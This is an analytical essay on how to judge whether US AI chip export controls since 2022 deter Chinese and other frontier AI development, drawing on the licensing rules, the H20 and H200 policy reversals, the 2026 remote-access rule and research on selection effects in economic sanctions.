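# How to judge whether AI chip export controls deter frontier AI development

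## The chip controls and why their success is hard to see

US export controls on AI chips ban sales of the most powerful chips to certain foreign buyers or require a government license for them. Their main target is China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, issued the first broad set in October 2022 and has revised it many times since. A central aim is to keep Chinese companies from training AI models close to the best in the world, and analysts disagree about whether the controls do that. Most of the evidence they cite concerns what companies that went ahead with AI development bought, smuggled and built. But the controls may also lead other companies and governments to start late, start small or never start, and those effects leave little evidence.

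### Chips and computing power

An AI chip is a processor specialized for multiplying large tables of numbers, with many thousands of calculations running in parallel. Training a language model consists almost entirely of this arithmetic. The model begins as billions of numbers set at random. The training program feeds it text, measures how badly it predicts the next word or piece of a word, adjusts every number slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of words.

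Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in July 2024, took 30.84 million hours of work by Nvidia's H100 chip. A single H100 would have needed about 3,500 years, but Meta ran up to 16,000 at once and finished in a few months. Frontier models since then have generally taken more computation. The chips also need fast links to one another because each has to share its results with the rest at every step, so a thousand chips scattered among a hundred buyers can't replace a thousand in one building. After training, every answer to a user takes further computation. People in the field call this computing power "compute", and a frontier AI program is an effort to train models near the best that exist at the time.

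US rules rate chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip does per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800.

Very few companies can make such chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most of them, and its rivals include AMD and Google. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all the advanced ones. The special memory they need comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuit patterns, and American and Japanese firms supply much of the other equipment. China has its own chip designers, most notably Huawei, and its own manufacturers, but they work without ASML's best machines. Because American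 tools and software are used throughout the supply chain, the US government claims authority even over chips that foreign factories make with them, under the foreign direct product rule.

### The rules since October 2022

The rules of October 7, 2022 required a license to send China any chip that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed (equivalent to a TPP of 4,800) and the speed of its links to other chips. The Bureau reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it would refuse unless the applicant gave a strong reason not to. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both limits. The company then designed the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, with the same arithmetic speed but slower links, and sold them legally.

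On October 17, 2023 the Bureau dropped the link-speed test, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. The new rules took effect on November 17. They also covered more countries. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists Macau and all 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, as subject to the presumption of denial. The regulations call those 22 countries Country Group D:5. From November 17 the license requirement also applied to Chinese companies abroad, so a Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore needed a license just as its parent did. Later changes left some doubt about that provision, and the Bureau confirmed it in guidance issued on May 31, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

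The most ambitious rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, was never enforced. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, in its last days, and it would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for close allies. According to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, the rule formally took effect on January 13 and gave companies until May 15 to comply, but on May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The formal rescission came only in November 2026.

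The government then reversed its policy on sales to China twice within a few months. Nvidia had designed another chip, the H20, to stay below the 2023 limits, with a TPP of about 2,400. In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that the government now required a license to sell the H20 to China, and that the company expected to write off up to $5.5 billion as a result. In July Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant licenses, and in August the administration began granting them in return for 15% of the revenue.

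President Trump loosened the controls further in December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip with nearly seven times the H20's processing performance, to approved customers in China. The rule that put this into effect, published on January 15 (Federal Register, 2026), replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The conditions are strict on paper. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. The rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' facilities in third countries, so an application to ship H200s to a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia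 would almost certainly be refused, even though one for Shanghai could be approved.

But a Chinese company could rent the chip in Malaysia from somebody else. The Bureau had concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Data centers abroad could therefore sell Chinese developers time on chips they could not import.

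The rule of November 19, 2026 narrows that exception. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center, anywhere, that the supplier knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. (The rule uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI" because an executive order changed the official term.) Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as an aggregate TPP of 12 million. That corresponds to about 760 H200s, far fewer than the 16,000 chips Meta used in 2024. Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social networks, is exempt. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the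 threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions".

The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion, in which third parties pass controlled chips to forbidden buyers. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. The rule also requires foreign foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-center chip unless they can show otherwise. Designers from restricted countries have fewer ways to show this. The requirement affects Chinese firms that design their own AI chips and look to foundries outside China to make them.

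The November rule also explicitly threatens countries that tolerate evasion. Commerce says it may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower standing in the US export control system. It is hard to judge from the history whether Commerce would carry out these threats. Anyone planning a frontier AI program in Shanghai or Kuala Lumpur has watched the rules tighten in April 2025, loosen that summer, loosen again over the winter and tighten in November 2026. Their decisions may have depended as much on what they expected the rules to be in two years as on the rules in force at the time.

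### Chipmaking tools and AI models

Restrictions on chipmaking equipment make the effect of the chip controls harder to isolate. The October 2022 rules limited what American toolmakers could sell to advanced Chinese factories, and the October 2023 rules added more types of machine. Japan and the Netherlands imposed their own restrictions in 2023, and the Dutch government had already kept ASML from shipping its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. A Chinese company considering a large program faces both the chip rules, which make computing power harder to buy, and the tool rules, which make it harder to produce at home. If the company holds back, an analyst cannot easily attribute the decision to one set of rules or the other.

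The other set covers AI models themselves. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of certain advanced models' weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, but that provision disappeared with the rest of the rule. Then, on June 12, 2026, Commerce sent the AI developer Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person anywhere could access its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company wrote that it understood the concern to be a way around Fable's safeguards and thought the finding too narrow to justify a recall. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to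 Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive the first known use of export control powers against a particular frontier model. The administration lifted the restrictions on June 30, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

That episode concerned who may use a finished model and didn't limit anyone's ability to train one, but its legal form matters here. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company that a particular item now needs a license without publishing a rule. The lawyer Egan (2026) points out in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* that the department has regularly used such letters for chips and chipmaking tools bound for China. The public learned of the Anthropic letter because the company announced it, and of the H20 restriction because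 Nvidia had to inform its shareholders. There may be other letters that haven't been made public, so an analyst trying to date each tightening of the controls could be working from an incomplete list.

### Tickets and slower drivers

To judge whether the chip controls have discouraged frontier AI development, one has to consider those who may have held back because of them, as well as the people caught and the programs that went ahead anyway. Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, used traffic laws to explain this problem in judging deterrence. He was writing in *Roundtable XI-9* by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), a set of reviews of Nicholas Miller's book on US efforts to stop the spread of the bomb. Drivers may keep to the speed limit, Fuhrmann wrote, if they expect the police to catch them and the fine to hurt. Judging a traffic law therefore requires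 considering the drivers who did not speed, who don't appear in a count of tickets.

The ticket count leaves out the successes, so it can make an effective fine look useless. Suppose a heavy fine persuades every ordinary driver to slow down. The drivers still collecting tickets will be the reckless and the rich, on whom fines have little effect, and a researcher who studied only them would conclude that fines don't work. Miller's figures for nuclear programs look similar. Once a country had begun work on a bomb, sanctions succeeded in three cases out of 22. Fuhrmann and Miller both point out that this low rate is compatible with a policy that stopped many countries from beginning.

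The people and companies that chip controls failed to deter are the easiest to see. They appear in smuggling prosecutions, refused licenses and additions to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organizations that need a license to receive US goods. In late November 2026, for example, Commerce added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for supplying US computing power to Chinese customers, and six other Southeast Asian entities. Strong Chinese models are also visible, and each comes from a developer that decided to go ahead. Cases of successful deterrence are harder to find. An internet company might have planned its own frontier model and settled for adapting someone else's, or an investor might have considered the likely supply of chips and put the money into something else. Neither would have had any reason to tell the US government or anyone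 else.

When the Bureau moved the H200 to case-by-case review, it estimated that the extra paperwork would include about 100 more license applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when the Bureau doesn't presume it will refuse them. If that estimate is roughly right, a count of refused licenses under the old policy missed about 100 applications a year that exporters thought weren't worth filing. These exporters sell chips rather than build AI models, but like deterred developers, they dropped out before there was anything to count.

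The comparison with traffic has limits, and some of them weaken the case for the controls. Many people drive slowly because they are in no hurry. Similarly, most countries without a frontier AI program lack the money, engineers or interest, and would lack them even if chips were sold freely. Counting them all as successes for the controls would be as bad a mistake as judging the controls by the smugglers. A fine also works only by influencing the driver's choice, whereas an export control restricts what a developer can buy as well. A Chinese developer with a small cluster may have given up on a bigger one, or may want it as much as ever and be unable to get the chips.

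This matters to the policy dispute that Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes. Anthropic and others want tighter controls while the United States still leads in compute. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, and his allies argue that tighter controls only hasten China's self-reliance. If the controls have kept some programs small and others from starting, loosening them would give up more than the visible record suggests. But if those programs were unlikely even without the controls, the United States is forgoing sales, and perhaps speeding up a rival chip industry, for less benefit than advocates of the controls suppose.

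## Deciding what would count as deterrence and as success

Two people can agree on every fact about the chip controls and still disagree about whether they work. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, assumes the controls are meant to slow Chinese AI and buy time for American developers, and predicts that export controls alone will largely fail to do this. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released strong models at low cost. But it accepts that the controls limit how much computing power Chinese companies have. A supporter could accept both facts and still call the policy a success, because DeepSeek might have done even better with more chips.

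Disputes over whether the controls work are easier to settle if the parties replace that question with narrower claims. A useful claim names an actor, something the actor might do, and how the controls change it. The analyst also has to decide which government aim to judge the change against, since a control can alter behavior without advancing that aim.

### Actors, acts and mechanisms

Export controls may change one actor's decision without changing the others'. A government with no frontier AI program decides whether to start one. A Chinese lab that already trains large models decides how much to scale up, and when. Chip sellers decide what to offer and to whom, while brokers and data center owners decide whether to supply Chinese customers. After the 2022 rules restricted the A100, for instance, Nvidia sold Chinese customers the A800 instead. The rules changed which chip Nvidia sold but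 did much less to hold back the labs that bought from it.

Deterrence means that an actor able to do something chooses not to, or does less, because of the consequences it expects. Denial means that the actor still wants to do it but cannot get the means, or enough of them. From outside, a lab with 5,000 chips looks the same in either case, but its next steps may show which applies. A lab facing denial keeps looking for licenses, rents chips abroad and pays well above the usual price, whereas a deterred lab stops looking. The difference matters if Washington loosens the rules, because a lab that was denied chips will buy at once, while a deterred lab may wait until it believes the change will last. After the reversals of 2025 and 2026, that could take a while.

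Either mechanism can cause delay, in which the actor does the same thing later. Measuring delay requires knowing when the lab trained its model and when it would have trained it without the controls, and only the first date is on record. The controls can also cause redirection, in which a lab puts its money and engineers into other work, such as more efficient algorithms, smaller models or software for Chinese chips. ("Diversion" already has another meaning in export control.) Redirection is hard to judge because an engineer who spends a year getting more out of each chip isn't building a bigger cluster that year, but the lab keeps the improvement when it gets more chips.

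These effects can occur together in a single project. The Internet Governance Project, a Georgia Tech research group that opposes the controls, cites a Reuters report that by March 2026 ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was working with Aolani Cloud on a project in Malaysia with roughly 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. The controls did not deter ByteDance from scaling up. They denied it the right to import those chips into China, and it looked for them in Malaysia instead. They may also have delayed it, depending on how soon it could have built the same project in China.

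The remote access rule of November 2026 also allows a prediction about data center owners. By a rough calculation, the Malaysian project is about a hundred times the rule's threshold. An analyst could therefore predict that owners serving Chinese developers on this scale will cut the service or seek a license by mid-February 2027, because they fear losing future supplies of American chips. This prediction specifies an actor, an act, a date and a mechanism, and it could turn out to be wrong. The claim that "the controls have failed because ByteDance has chips" specifies only an actor and can't be tested in the same way.

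### Penalties that restraint avoids

Unlike nuclear sanctions, most chip controls on China apply whatever China does. The United States threatens to cut a country's aid or trade if it pursues a bomb, and the country can keep both by not pursuing one. The October 2022 chip rule, by contrast, based the license requirement on the destination, and since 2023 the requirement has also covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A Shanghai company that wants B200s to forecast the weather faces the same presumption of denial as one that wants them for a frontier model, and promising never to train such a model would not help it.

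Suppose a company expects a frontier program to bring in V dollars more than it costs. With no controls, it starts the program if V is above zero. Then suppose the United States threatens a penalty of S dollars for starting, and the company puts the chance of suffering it at p. Starting is now worth V − pS and abstaining is worth nothing, so the company abstains if pS is greater than V.

Suppose instead that the United States imposes a loss L on the company whether it starts or not. Starting is now worth V − L and abstaining is worth −L. The difference is still V, so L doesn't affect the choice. An unconditional control affects the decision only by making the program more expensive or less likely to succeed. If it reduces the program's value by d, the company abstains when d exceeds V.

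A company may hold back because compute has become too expensive, and that counts as deterrence in the broad sense. Strategists call something similar "deterrence by denial", but the phrase is unhelpful here because deterrence and denial are the two mechanisms an analyst most needs to keep separate. Deterrence in the strict sense requires a penalty that the actor can avoid by holding back, and the controls on China offer very little of that. They could even raise V, because a Chinese company or ministry has more to gain from its own chips and models if it could lose access to American chips at any moment. This is a version of the critics' argument about self-reliance.

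The government gave up conditions based on use because, by 2022, officials doubted that they could tell one use from another. *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says the United States used to refuse exports to China if the items were designed or likely to be used for military purposes, or if selling them would make it lose its advantage over competitors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) says in its passage on chip manufacturing that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which joins civilian and defense industry, makes it harder to tell which items are meant for restricted uses. A conditional threat works only if somebody can check the condition, and an outsider can hardly check what a company in Shenzhen computes on chips it owns.

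Some recent rules have conditions, but these conditions rarely concern frontier AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule on the H200, offers case-by-case review only to exporters who show, among other things, that American customers will not have to wait longer for chips. The existing bans on military uses and users still apply. No condition limits the size of the models that an approved buyer trains for itself.

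The November rule comes closer to rewarding restraint. A Chinese company can keep renting advanced chips abroad if it stays below the threshold or uses them for commercial recommender systems. Morrison Foerster notes that the threshold covers linked data centers as well as single ones, and that the license requirement also applies if an owner later changes how it uses its existing chips. Both customer and owner therefore have a reason to stay below the threshold. If many rental contracts were just under 12 million TPP, that would be some of the best evidence of deterrence an analyst could get, although each customer might still be renting more in total from several unconnected owners.

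China has also obtained relief from US controls for reasons unrelated to AI. In November 2025 the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule, which extends Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* describes China's side of the arrangement as general licenses for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium and other materials. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extends the suspension to January 10, 2027. An official in Beijing could reasonably conclude that control over minerals brings more relief than any restraint in AI would.

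Strict deterrence is possible further along the supply chain. A seller that ships without a license risks prosecution, and can avoid that risk by not shipping. Data center owners can lose access to American technology, as Megaspeed did when Commerce put it on the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes Commerce's stated ground, a "significant risk" of the seven companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion. Commerce did not find that Megaspeed had diverted any chips.

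Listing companies on suspicion raises p, the chance of punishment for a broker that diverts chips, because the government needs less proof. But it also creates some chance, q, of punishment for a broker that doesn't. The deterrent effect is (p − q) × S, so a government that punished honest brokers as often as dishonest ones would deter nobody. Slow enforcement lowers p. Rhodium Group recounts reports, which other brokers have presumably read, that Commerce stalled the Megaspeed listing for months despite pressure from the Treasury Secretary.

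Governments of third countries can also face conditional terms. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the AI Diffusion Rule as giving access to advanced chips and models to destinations that accepted certain safety and security measures. The November 2026 rule is harsher and includes threats against countries that tolerate evasion. Both rules mainly require countries to keep American technology out of the wrong hands, so a government that guarded its chips well could train its own frontier model without triggering the penalty. The United States hardly ever threatens anyone for developing frontier AI as such. If the controls deter that development, they do so mostly through the price and supply of compute, or by deterring potential suppliers.

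### What the government has said it wants

Officials have given several aims for the controls since 2022, and the same evidence can show success on one and failure on another. In the October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips or develop AI "for uses that are contrary to U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". The uses it named were military decision-making, autonomous weapons, weapons design, intelligence and surveillance. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restated the purpose as restricting exports that would advance military modernization and surveillance. The natural test of this aim is what the Chinese army and police can do. The popularity of a Chinese chatbot would not show that the controls had failed, nor would a widening lag behind American chatbots show that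 they had worked if the army had all the chips it needed.

Three weeks before the 2022 rule, Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader goal. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said the United States had previously tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" in key technologies, but for advanced chips it must now "maintain as large of a lead as possible". This goal covers all Chinese AI, including civilian labs, and sets no fixed lead that would count as success. A two-year lead would be a failure if better controls could have made it three. By October 2024 he was stressing the narrower goal again. Medill on the Hill's *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling Chinese trade, underscores export controls* (2024) reports him saying that companies should not sell technology that could give a rival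 a military advantage, but that returning to the Cold War's near-total ban on trade would be a mistake.

In the 2022 speech, Sullivan also used the example of Russia to argue that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries". Judged by stock prices, the controls have cost American companies far more than their Chinese targets. The Internet Governance Project cites an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that export controls since 2010 have cut the market value of Chinese targets by $18 billion and that of affected American companies by $158 billion. But the estimate covers far more than AI chips, and share prices are a poor measure of how much the controls limit what a lab can train.

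The Trump administration's aims are easier to meet. In the January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said its conditions were meant to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States" in a harmful way. That aim would still be met if China closed most of the gap. In November, the bureau's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) combined two goals that are in tension: preventing the use of remote computing to get around the restrictions, and promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology. Every Chinese developer that switches to Huawei counts against the second goal, even if switching delays the developer by two years.

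These documents mostly describe denial, using the verbs "limit" and "restrict". A legal commentary, *United States Announces Export Controls*, likewise describes the 2022 rule as an attempt to prevent China from using, making and developing high-end chips. None of these documents includes a commitment to persuade would-be developers not to begin. If the controls have had that effect, it is a benefit beyond what the government promised, and finding no sign of it does not by itself show that the policy failed by its own standards.

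### Results that would change minds

Supporters and critics disagree partly about how much a delay matters. The Internet Governance Project observes that the argument has moved from whether controls can contain China to "for how long", and doubts that a lead of six or nine months in chips would decide a real conflict. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and its allies think that AI may soon automate its own development and give whoever is ahead at that moment a decisive advantage. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argued in February that tight controls might make sense if superintelligence were close, but that progress had reached a plateau. The plateau did not last, so by Brookings' own reasoning the case for tight controls is now stronger. Evidence about the pace of AI progress can help show how much a delay matters, but it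 cannot show that the controls caused one.

The other main question is whether the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking. Rhodium's scenarios for 2030 compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. If Chinese chip production grows slowly, the American advantage is 17-fold under tight controls and fivefold under loose ones. If it grows fast, the advantage is fivefold under tight controls and threefold under loose ones. Tight controls therefore preserve a larger advantage if Chinese production is the same under either policy. But if tight controls cause the fast growth, and loose ones would have kept it slow, the advantage is fivefold either way. Tight controls would then give the United States no additional advantage in 2030, though they may have done so earlier. All four outcomes would satisfy the January 2026 aim.

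Critics who argue that the controls caused China's domestic suppliers to grow need more evidence than the growth itself. The Internet Governance Project points out that domestic suppliers' share of China's market for chipmaking equipment was below 15% before the controls and rose from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025. But since December 2025, Beijing has also required factories seeking approval for new capacity to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers, and American restrictions on chipmaking tools probably affect this share more than those on AI chips.

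In the table below, "success" means that the controls led an actor to do less, or to act later, in a way that serves the aim of widening the American lead. "No effect" means that the actor ended up where it would have been anyway. "Failure" means that the controls backfired and helped the other side. The table separates the last two because they call for different remedies, though critics often call both "failure".

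| Actor and act | Success | No effect | Failure | Observations that fit more than one | Results that should change minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government with no program: starting one | It drops or shrinks a real plan because it expects too few chips | It never had a plan, or goes ahead regardless | It starts a program because it no longer trusts American supply | No program exists (success or no effect) | Critics: budget papers that give chip supply as the reason for dropping a plan. Supporters: papers showing that money, staff or lack of interest had already settled the matter |
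| Existing Chinese lab: scaling up, and when | It trains smaller models, or trains them later, and trails the frontier by more than it otherwise would | It trains the same model on the same date with chips from elsewhere | Chinese chips or better methods take it further than American chips would have | A strong model trained on few chips (any of the three); few H200 purchases after January 2026, since Beijing also restricts imports | Critics: labs that gain chips when rules loosen catch up faster than labs that don't. Supporters: the lag stays the same whether chips are scarce or plentiful |
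| Chip seller: supplying China | It stops selling, and buyers find no close substitute | It sells a redesigned chip that serves buyers almost as well | Its lost sales finance Chinese rivals that end up supplying more than it would have | Falling sales in China (controls, Chinese import policy or weak demand) | Critics: Chinese chip output grows no faster than it would have without the controls. Supporters: the extra Chinese output exceeds the American supply withheld |
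| Broker or data center owner: supplying Chinese customers | It turns them away, and they end up with less compute | It carries on, or another owner takes the customers | The customers move for good to suppliers that don't depend on American technology, and get more compute there | Few prosecutions or listings (good compliance or weak enforcement); contracts just below the threshold | Critics: the total compute that Chinese labs rent abroad falls after mid-February 2027, and they don't replace it at home. Supporters: the total does not fall |

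## How selection hides successful threats

A penalty deters only if the actor expects the government to carry it out. The actor has to guess what the government would do if the actor went ahead, and the government has to guess how determined the actor is. Political scientists who study economic sanctions analyze this as a game between a "sender", which makes the threat, and a "target", which responds to it. The game gives a reason to expect that most of the penalties a government carries out will fail.

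### The threat game

The sender can accept the status quo or threaten to cut off some trade unless the target changes a policy. If the sender makes a threat, the target concedes or defies it. If the target defies it, the sender backs down or imposes the sanctions. *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi, 2021) describes a version in which the target gets a last chance to concede after the sanctions begin.

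Suppose, using invented numbers, that the target gains 50 from a program if nobody interferes and 0 if it gives the program up at once. It would lose 80 under full sanctions and 8 under brief sanctions, which end as soon as it gives in. We can predict what both sides will do by working backward from the last move. Once sanctions begin, holding out leaves the target with 50 − 80 = −30 and giving in leaves it with −8, so it gives in. The sender expects this and will impose sanctions if stopping the program is worth more to it than it would lose from brief sanctions. If so, the target expects sanctions and concedes as soon as it is threatened, because 0 is better than −8, and the sender never has to impose them.

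A target that gains 90 from its program would continue it despite losing 80 to sanctions, because it would still be 10 ahead. A sender that knew this would not threaten the target, since sanctions would hurt the sender without stopping the program. So if each side knows what the other wants, every threat that is made succeeds and nobody imposes sanctions.

Governments do impose sanctions. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) lists the usual explanations: one side misjudges the other's determination, neither trusts the other to keep a bargain, or the dispute leaves no room for compromise. In Morgan and Kobayashi's version, the sender can't tell the two kinds of target apart, so a target with the 50-point program may defy a threat, hoping the sender will mistake it for the other kind and back down. Suppose the two kinds are equally common, stopping a program is worth 40 points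 to the sender, and the sender loses 10 points if sanctions last and 1 if they are brief. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its strategy, about a quarter of the targets with the 50-point program bluff, and the sender imposes sanctions on about 86% of the targets that defy it.

Of 100 threats, 37 then succeed immediately. The sender retreats in 9 cases and imposes sanctions in 54, and 11 of those 54 targets give in. An analyst who studied only the sanctions would report a success rate of 20%, although the sender got its way in 48 of the 100 cases.

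The remote access rule of November 2026 starts a game like this between Commerce and data center owners. Owners that need more American chips and believe Commerce will carry out its threat will comply, so Commerce will have no reason to punish them. Commerce will mostly punish owners that doubted the threat or had little to lose by ignoring it.

### Disputes with public threats

Testing the game requires a list of threats that includes those that worked at once, which is hard to compile for security disputes. A threat that works quickly may leave few documents, and governments often classify those. The target would rather not reveal that it gave in, and the sender may want to spare an ally embarrassment. When Drezner was writing, most scholars relied on a dataset by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, who put the success rate of sanctions from 1900 to 1990 at 34%. Only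 five of their 116 cases ended at the threat stage, and they coded four of those five as complete successes. A later list from the institute that published the dataset had five cases for Russia in the 1990s, while Drezner had found 39.

He therefore turned to disputes in which American law makes officials issue their threats openly. Other scholars had already compiled three sets of these, in which the United States wanted countries to lower trade barriers, respect core labor standards, or protect the environment. A concession counted as significant only if the target carried out what it had promised. If a country changed its law but didn't enforce it, the concession counted as nominal.

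| Subject of dispute | Significant concessions where the dispute ended at the threat | Significant concessions where the United States imposed sanctions | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) | 0.105 |
| Labor standards | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 (0%) | 0.007 |
| Environment | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) | below 0.001 |
| All 195 disputes | 90 of 135 (66.7%) | 25 of 60 (41.7%) | about 0.001 |

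Only the trade result is not statistically significant. If the stage at which a dispute ended were unrelated to its outcome, chance would still produce a gap that wide about one time in ten. The labor result is significant but rests on only seven cases of imposed sanctions. The environmental result is the most solid. The sanctions that succeeded there fit the game fairly well, since many targets gave in within days, once they realized the United States had not been bluffing.

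Combining the three sets understates the gap. Environmental disputes, in which even imposed sanctions worked about half the time, make up 38 of the 60 cases in the third column. Measuring the gap within each set and then averaging gives about 35 percentage points instead of 25.

The gap nearly closes with a different denominator, however. The 66.7% figure leaves out every threat that the target defied and the United States then carried out. All 195 disputes involved a threat, and 90 of the threats (46%) brought significant concessions before any sanctions began. That is hardly better than the 42% success rate for the sanctions themselves, so these figures do not show that threats work much better than sanctions. But 90 of the 115 successes, or 78%, came before the United States imposed anything, and a study of imposed sanctions would have missed them all.

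Selection can also make threats look more effective than they are. Drezner acknowledges that officials may not make threats they expect to fail, in which case the list of threats contains too many easy targets. But some countries may change course before anyone threatens them, and even his data would miss those successes.

It is harder to say whether disputes over tariffs and fishing nets tell us anything about security. Robert Pape, a political scientist who thinks sanctions almost never work, had argued for treating the two separately because security disputes have higher stakes, military force is a possibility, and governments care about more than wealth. Drezner replies that at least six statistical studies had looked for evidence that military threats help sanctions succeed, and none had found any. He adds that most demands in the standard dataset were for modest changes. His best argument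 is that higher stakes would make targets more stubborn at both stages, so success rates would fall but successes would still come mainly at the threat stage.

That argument assumes that security disputes have the same strategic structure as trade disputes, and even if they do, it doesn't show how often threats over security succeed. The 92% from environmental disputes is therefore not a reliable guide to how governments would respond to threats over frontier AI. The demands also differ. In all 195 disputes, the United States told a government to change something it was already doing, and could check whether it had. The chip controls make no comparable demand of Chinese labs, so the comparison is better suited to data center owners and to the countries that Commerce has threatened for tolerating evasion.

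### Larger datasets and weaker results

A much larger collection of threats is now available in the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi 2014) updated the dataset, which contains 1,412 cases. In 567 of them, the sender threatened sanctions but never imposed them. If negotiated settlements count as successes, the target gave way in 262 of these cases (46%) and in 314 of the cases in which the sender imposed sanctions (37%). Threats alone succeeded more often, as in the 195 American disputes, but the gap is much smaller, and here most of the successes came after imposition.

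Morgan and Kobayashi analyzed a subset of these cases, using a stricter definition of success that excludes negotiated settlements. Of 625 threats, 134 (21%) succeeded immediately. Targets defied the other 491, and senders imposed sanctions in 285 of those cases, succeeding in 93 (33%). Threats therefore had a lower success rate than imposed sanctions when measured as a share of all threats. As a share of the disputes that ended at the threat, which is how Drezner counted, their success rate was 39%, slightly higher than that of imposed sanctions. A study of imposed sanctions would miss 134 of the 227 total successes (59%).

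Threats were less successful when the sender wanted to stop military action, settle a territorial conflict or prevent the target from arming others, although this result was weaker in some versions of the analysis. This is another reason not to apply success rates from trade disputes to frontier AI.

Morgan and Kobayashi also tested whether senders and targets behave as the game predicts, and found that they mostly don't. In the game, for example, a target that defies a threat of very costly sanctions must be determined to resist, so the sender should be less likely to impose them, but in the data senders were more likely to. Threats should also work better when the issue matters more to the sender, but the security cases suggest the opposite. They concluded that this version of the game, which Morgan helped devise, predicts a good deal correctly but gets the causes wrong.

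They suggest looking at companies instead. Companies have to obey the sanctions that governments announce, and they respond by finding new suppliers and customers, changing their products or breaking the law. The cost of sanctions may therefore come mostly at the start, while companies adjust. A government might give in to a threat to avoid that cost, but have little reason to give in a year later, when its companies have already borne it. This could explain why threats succeed where sanctions fail, without assuming that each side had worked out the other's next move.

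Chips seem to fit this account. A Chinese developer that has rewritten its software for Huawei's processors has already done much of the work that losing Nvidia's would require, and switching back would take more work. If the controls ever discouraged such a company, they probably did so most strongly before it switched. Its behavior in 2026 would then be a poor guide to how the same controls affected it in 2022.

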